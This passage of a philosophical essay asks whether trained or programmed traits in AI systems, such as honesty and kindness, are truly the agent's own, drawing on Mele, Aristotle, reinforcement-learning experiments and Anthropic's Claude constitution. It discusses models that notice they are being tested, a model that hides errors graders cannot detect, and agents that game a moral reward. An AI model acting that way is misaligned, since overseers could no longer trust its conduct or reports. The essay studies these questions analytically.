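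Neither test avoids the problem that a model may recognise it is being tested. Testers could compare the model's conduct in staged cases with records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. They could also run the same case while strengthening and then weakening the model's internal sense of being tested. An honest agent would tell the truth both in tests and in ordinary work, though it might well notice the difference and even remark on it.

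## Whether it matters that the disposition was programmed or trained

Two agents could do equally well on all these tests even if they acquired their honesty in different ways. Crandall drew a similar contrast between two traits of S#, saying that its programmers built in its honesty but that the program learned loyalty. Many people would give S# less credit for a trait because it was programmed and more credit for one because it was learned.

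The difference between programming and training a disposition is smaller than it sounds, because S# learned its loyalty under a selection rule that its designers wrote. Under a different rule, S# would have been less loyal to the same partners.

In people, both innate and learned dispositions can count as moral traits. A man who has been gentle since infancy is as gentle as one who learned to control his temper at 30, though people may admire the second man more. So even if a trait's origin affects how much credit an agent deserves for it, the agent may still have the trait.

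### Traits that somebody else implants

Some philosophers think that responsibility depends on an agent's history. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, retells a story by Alfred Mele that supports this view. Ann is a philosopher who works hard and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. The dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists alter her mind until her values match Ann's. The change surprises Beth, but she now loves her work and fully approves of her new life.

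Ann and Beth now think and choose alike, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs her own conduct to the degree that responsibility requires. (Engineers use the word for machines that merely run without supervision.) If he is right, the difference must lie in how the two women acquired their values.

Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson disagree with Mele. Frankfurt thinks people are responsible for acts whose motives they identify with, whatever caused those motives. Watson can't see why another person's purposes should take away someone's freedom if natural causes don't. But even if Mele's story gives Beth's colleagues a reason not to credit her for being hard-working after the operation, she still has that trait, and they would be right to say so.

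The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply the historical view to machines. They argue that a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would still not be responsible, because engineers gave it its character. But the scientists overrode values Beth already had, while a newly built robot has no earlier values to override. John Martin Fischer agrees with Mele about Beth, but he thinks a man whose creator arranged his character before birth has his own way of reasoning, because nobody replaced an earlier one.

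Gudmunsen agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about most machines, but for a different reason. He proposes that an agent is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is the act's causal source, meaning the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. What parents do is usually not the causal source of their grown child's acts. They decide to have a child but don't choose its genes, and an ordinary upbringing controls some habits and tastes but not most of what the adult does. Indoctrination by a cult from birth may be the causal source of what the person later does. Designers' choices are normally the causal source of a machine's acts, because what it does depends so closely on what they chose to build.

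The proposal implies that Beth would be responsible for acting on her new values if a freak electrical field had changed her in exactly the same way, because no other agent would be their source. Gudmunsen accepts this awkward consequence. Beth's colleagues would probably find her diligence equally foreign to her whether a field or another agent had changed her. Fischer finds it hard to see why an agent at the start of the causal chain should matter if that agent never intended the result.

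Since Gudmunsen's condition doesn't require the designers to have intended a trait, it seems to count against S#'s loyalty as well as its honesty. The designers didn't plan the loyalty, but their choice of rule is the most reliable cause of it. Learning helps an agent meet the condition only if it weakens the designers' influence on what the agent does. Gudmunsen thinks that standard machine learning doesn't weaken it enough, and that the most promising way to get a responsible machine is to let it evolve.

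Language models are a harder case than he allows, because much of what they do derives from text by millions of people who weren't designing a model. And if a designer's control makes a trait less the model's own, then a model's honesty would be less its own if its developer carefully trained it to be honest than if the developer left the matter to chance. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt that the designer's control determines whether a trait is the model's own.

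### Upbringing, habit and evolution

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contains the classic defence of character acquired through training. He holds that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He then raises the difficulty that anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He answers that a pupil can produce a correct sentence by luck or because a teacher prompts him, but knows grammar only when he produces it from his own knowledge. A child who returns a lost toy because her father insists is like the prompted pupil. Later she may return things because she sees that they belong to somebody else.

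On this account, nearly everyone begins learning virtue from other people's instructions, and a learner becomes fully virtuous when she comes to act from her own understanding. Aristotle also thinks children and animals can be born with natural virtues such as courage, but without practical wisdom these can do harm, just as a strong man who can't see falls heavily. S#'s built-in honesty is at best a natural virtue, since S# carries out a threat to enforce an unfair bargain as faithfully as it keeps a fair promise. Because S# lacks understanding, Aristotle would deny that either of its traits is a full virtue, however it acquired them.

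Defenders of the historical view can reply that a child isn't just the product of her parents. She argues with them, meets other families and eventually decides what to keep. Aristotle thinks adults are partly responsible for their characters, because they chose many of the acts that formed them. Training also strengthens some of a model's own outputs, but the developers decide which ones. This difference is real, but it again affects only how much credit the model deserves for a trait, since a girl from a strict home can grow up honest without ever questioning the honesty her parents taught her.

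Stenseke takes an approach close to Aristotle's. He proposes a virtue-based framework and argues that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practices the machines will work in.

Evolution gives a further reason not to dismiss a trait because of its origin. Biologists usually explain human kindness by saying that ancestors who cared for their children, and who helped those who helped them, left more descendants. If no disposition could be moral once it had been selected for its benefits, human kindness wouldn't be moral either. This doesn't mean that every beneficial disposition is moral. As Gudmunsen notes, selection might favour parents who abandon a child in desperate circumstances, and that wouldn't make it right to do so.

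### Being shaped by reward and wanting reward

Natural selection shaped mothers by how well they spread their genes, but a mother who gets up at night for a crying baby isn't trying to spread hers. Similarly, training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, but the trained system may end up pursuing the reward, something that usually came with it, or nothing at all.

Suppose parents praise their three children whenever one of them admits to breaking something. The same praise shapes all three, but only one of them becomes honest. That child grows up to admit mistakes because other people need to know about them. Another admits them because she loves praise. The third noticed that his parents could praise him only for things they found out about, so he admits what others would discover anyway and hides the rest.

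Sceptics overlook this when they argue that a model tells the truth only because developers rewarded it for doing so, and therefore cares only about reward. The same argument would show that the mother cares only about her genes. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they argue that a model must value honesty because developers rewarded it. If the people who graded the model's answers couldn't detect subtle falsehoods, they also rewarded answers that only seemed honest, and the model may have become like the third child.

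A trait's history can be evidence about what the trait is, even if the history doesn't matter in itself. Knowing that graders checked every claim carefully during a model's training gives more reason to trust the model than knowing that they skimmed. The model's conduct could later outweigh this evidence, just as an employer stops relying on a bookkeeper's references after working with her for ten years.

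The comparison with evolution is a weaker defence of S# than of other trained systems. S# tracks its earnings and acts on them, whereas a mother doesn't count her descendants or leave a child who reduces their number. A sceptic is therefore right that S#'s loyalty depends on what it earns.

### Agents with a moral reward

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) tried replacing the score with moral standards by writing several moral theories into the rewards of learning agents. This combines both sides of Crandall's contrast, since the designers programmed the standards and the agents learned how to meet them.

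The agents played three games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, a player is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is best for both players, but a player who cooperates alone does poorly. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both the temptation to exploit and the risk of cooperating alone. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
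|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A selfish agent learned from these payoffs. The others learned from a moral reward that the researchers calculated after each round. In the formulas below, *r* is the agent's own payoff and *r′* is its partner's.

| Agent | Reward for the round |
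|---|---|
| **Selfish** | *r* |
| **Utilitarian** | *r* + *r′* |
| **Duty-based** | −5 for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 − \|*r* − *r′*\|/(*r* + *r′*) |
| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| **Mixed** | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

Equality and kindness are meant to represent virtues, and the mixed agent combines them. Suppose that two agents are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and the partner cooperated in the previous round. If the partner cooperates again and the equality agent defects, the payoffs are 4 and 1, so its reward is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Cooperating would have earned it 1. The rewards for this round are as follows:

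| Agent | Cooperates with a cooperator | Defects on a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Defects on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Utilitarian** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Duty-based** | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In this round, the selfish agent does better by defecting, and the equality agent does better by matching its partner's move. The other four do better by cooperating, no matter what their partner does.

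Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every other type and with itself for 10,000 rounds, and repeated each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, duty-based, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with each other, and the selfish agent exploited them in every run. Two equality agents defected on each other in half of the runs, which earned them the same reward as cooperating would have. Equality agents also exploited the more cooperative types in 15% to 20% of runs, though this disappeared with longer training.

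The selfish agent cooperated more in games where it had less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in 21% of runs and with the four cooperative types in over 40%. In the Stag Hunt, it did so with those four types in over 55%. Its reward was the same in all three games, so we could learn little about its character from a good record in the Stag Hunt.

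The formulas don't explain why the duty-based agent kept cooperating after its partner had started defecting in every round. Both moves then earned it 0, so its reward didn't favor cooperating. The agent's apparent saintliness may just be a side effect of how the program chooses between equally good moves.

The duty-based agents behaved more strangely when they could choose their partners. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes populations of 16 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers added four antisocial types, including one rewarded for defecting and one that tried to minimise the total payoff. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Before choosing a partner, an agent saw what every other agent had done in its latest game.

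Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, where most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was about 60% where most were duty-based, although the duty-based agents cooperated almost all the time. They tended to choose antisocial partners, who exploited them. Their rule penalised them only for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated, so choosing a known defector was the safest way to avoid breaking it. Duty-based agents earned the fewest game points of any type, but often earned high moral rewards.

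People do something similar when they avoid making promises so that they will never break one. A person who did this would care more about her own clean record than about the people the rule protects. It would be a stretch to say the same of these agents, but they show how a system can satisfy a moral reward without doing what its designers intended. The damage also went beyond the duty-based agents, because their choices kept rewarding the antisocial agents.

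### Whether an agent paid for kindness is kind

The kindness agent in these experiments earns 5 whenever it cooperates. Suppose the partner's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 3 to 0.5. The partner would then be better off if the agent defected, which would give it 1. The kindness agent would still earn 5 for cooperating, so it would keep cooperating even though this left its partner worse off. The utilitarian agent's reward for cooperating would fall to 3.5, while defecting would still earn it 5. If it was still learning and experimenting, it would switch to defecting, which would benefit its partner. The utilitarian agent therefore comes closer to kindness than the kindness agent does, because its reward depends partly on its partner's payoff.

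An agent that acts for a moral reward, such as one based on its partner's welfare, could still be kind. Some people would object that acting for any reward rules out kindness, but this treats the reward as a wage. Depending on what the agent is aiming at, the reward could be more like the enjoyment that Aristotle thought a generous person takes in giving. He thought that someone who gives reluctantly isn't yet generous. A generous person's enjoyment doesn't make her greedy, because she gives for the other person's sake and enjoys it when the gift does some good.

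The 2023 agents are too simple to aim at anything beyond their estimates of future reward. They use Q-learning, the method that produced high prices in the pricing experiments. For each situation *s* and move *a*, the agent stores an estimate *Q*, which it revises after every round:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

*R* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate of the value of the best move there. Tennant and colleagues set the learning rate *α* at 0.01 and *γ*, the weight on future rewards, at 0.9. The situation is the last pair of moves. There are four possible pairs and two possible moves after each, so everything the agent has learned is stored in eight numbers.

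The kindness agent's estimate for cooperating approaches 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, and its estimate for defecting once and then cooperating approaches 0.9 × 50, or 45. It cooperates because the first estimate is higher. If the designers stopped the reward but left the learning on, the estimate for cooperating with a steady cooperator would shrink by a thousandth each round. After about 105 rounds it would fall below 45, and the agent would defect. If the designers also switched off the learning, the agent would cooperate forever.

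Whether this agent "only does it for the reward" depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with motives. People's kindness can also fade when it gets no response, so fading alone doesn't prove that the kindness was mercenary. A better reason to deny that the agent is kind is that none of its eight numbers represents a partner who could be better or worse off. A more complex agent might represent a partner's welfare and act on it, even if a reward had taught it to.

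In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language-model agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with duty-based and utilitarian rewards. Anyone can read the values in these rewards, whereas the more common method, training on people's preferences between answers, leaves the values implicit. The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same form.

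*MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove that the morality generalises. It also criticises the method for shaping the agent's moves but not its reasoning. This gap is important here because the moves alone don't show why the agent made them.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o without a reward signal. The training examples are decisions calculated for a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves before the other. A model trained this way has received no reward that it could have come to want, but it may still only be imitating a moral player. Ruling out a desire for reward therefore isn't enough to establish a moral motive.

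Retraining a selfish agent also resembles what the scientists did to Beth. On Fischer's view, an agent that was cooperative from the start might own its cooperativeness, while one that researchers had converted from selfishness might not. But earlier training had produced the selfish strategy, so it is doubtful that the strategy was ever the agent's own in the way that Beth's love of a varied life was hers.

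### Training a model's character

Developers now try to train a whole character into the models they release. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character it wants them to have, which it uses in training.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude than most people follow. It wants Claude to avoid white lies and technically true statements that mislead people. The standard applies to sincere assertions, so Claude may write a one-sided essay or play a character at a user's request. The MASK researchers, by contrast, could count a false speech written for a politician as a lie. Anthropic doesn't absolutely prohibit dishonesty, but comes close to doing so.

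The company also hopes that Claude will experience these values as its own rather than as outside constraints. It argues that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that a model can act freely in at least one sense if its actions coherently express values it endorses on reflection. This argument resembles Frankfurt's and Aristotle's.

Critics can answer that Beth endorsed her new values too. The training that produced Claude's honesty also produced its approval of honesty, so the approval adds little independent evidence. Anthropic concedes something similar when it says that Claude's agreement with the constitution isn't strong evidence that the company got it right. A person's endorsement of their values counts for more if they have encountered serious alternatives and could have rejected the values they grew up with. A model has read about more alternatives than any person has,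 but it is unclear whether its training left it able to adopt one. Being too open to alternatives would also be a fault, since people would have little reason to trust an agent that a clever stranger could talk out of being honest.

Another criticism is about the company's conduct. Gudmunsen discusses arguments by the philosophers Chomanski and Musiał that deliberately designing an artificial person is manipulative. Chomanski's example is a servant whose makers ensure that it finds its deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs, so that it would hardly choose any other life. His argument predates the constitution, but it applies to any company that trains a model to want to help and sells that help. It applies less well to honesty, which can work against the maker's interests, as when a user asks whether a rival's product would suit them better. Even if Chomanski is right that the makers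 have done wrong, the servant may still be devoted.

Anthropic also benefits commercially if people trust Claude. That makes the company a little like Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers honestly because it is good for business, but a model need not share its developer's motives. Parents might raise their daughter to be honest because they want someone reliable to run the family shop, and she could still be honest for much better reasons than theirs.

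Further training could presumably remove Claude's honesty, as moral training removed a selfish strategy in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues. That wouldn't show that the honesty belongs to whoever controls the training. The scientists who gave Beth a love of hard work could also have taken Ann's away, and that wouldn't show that Ann's had never been her own.
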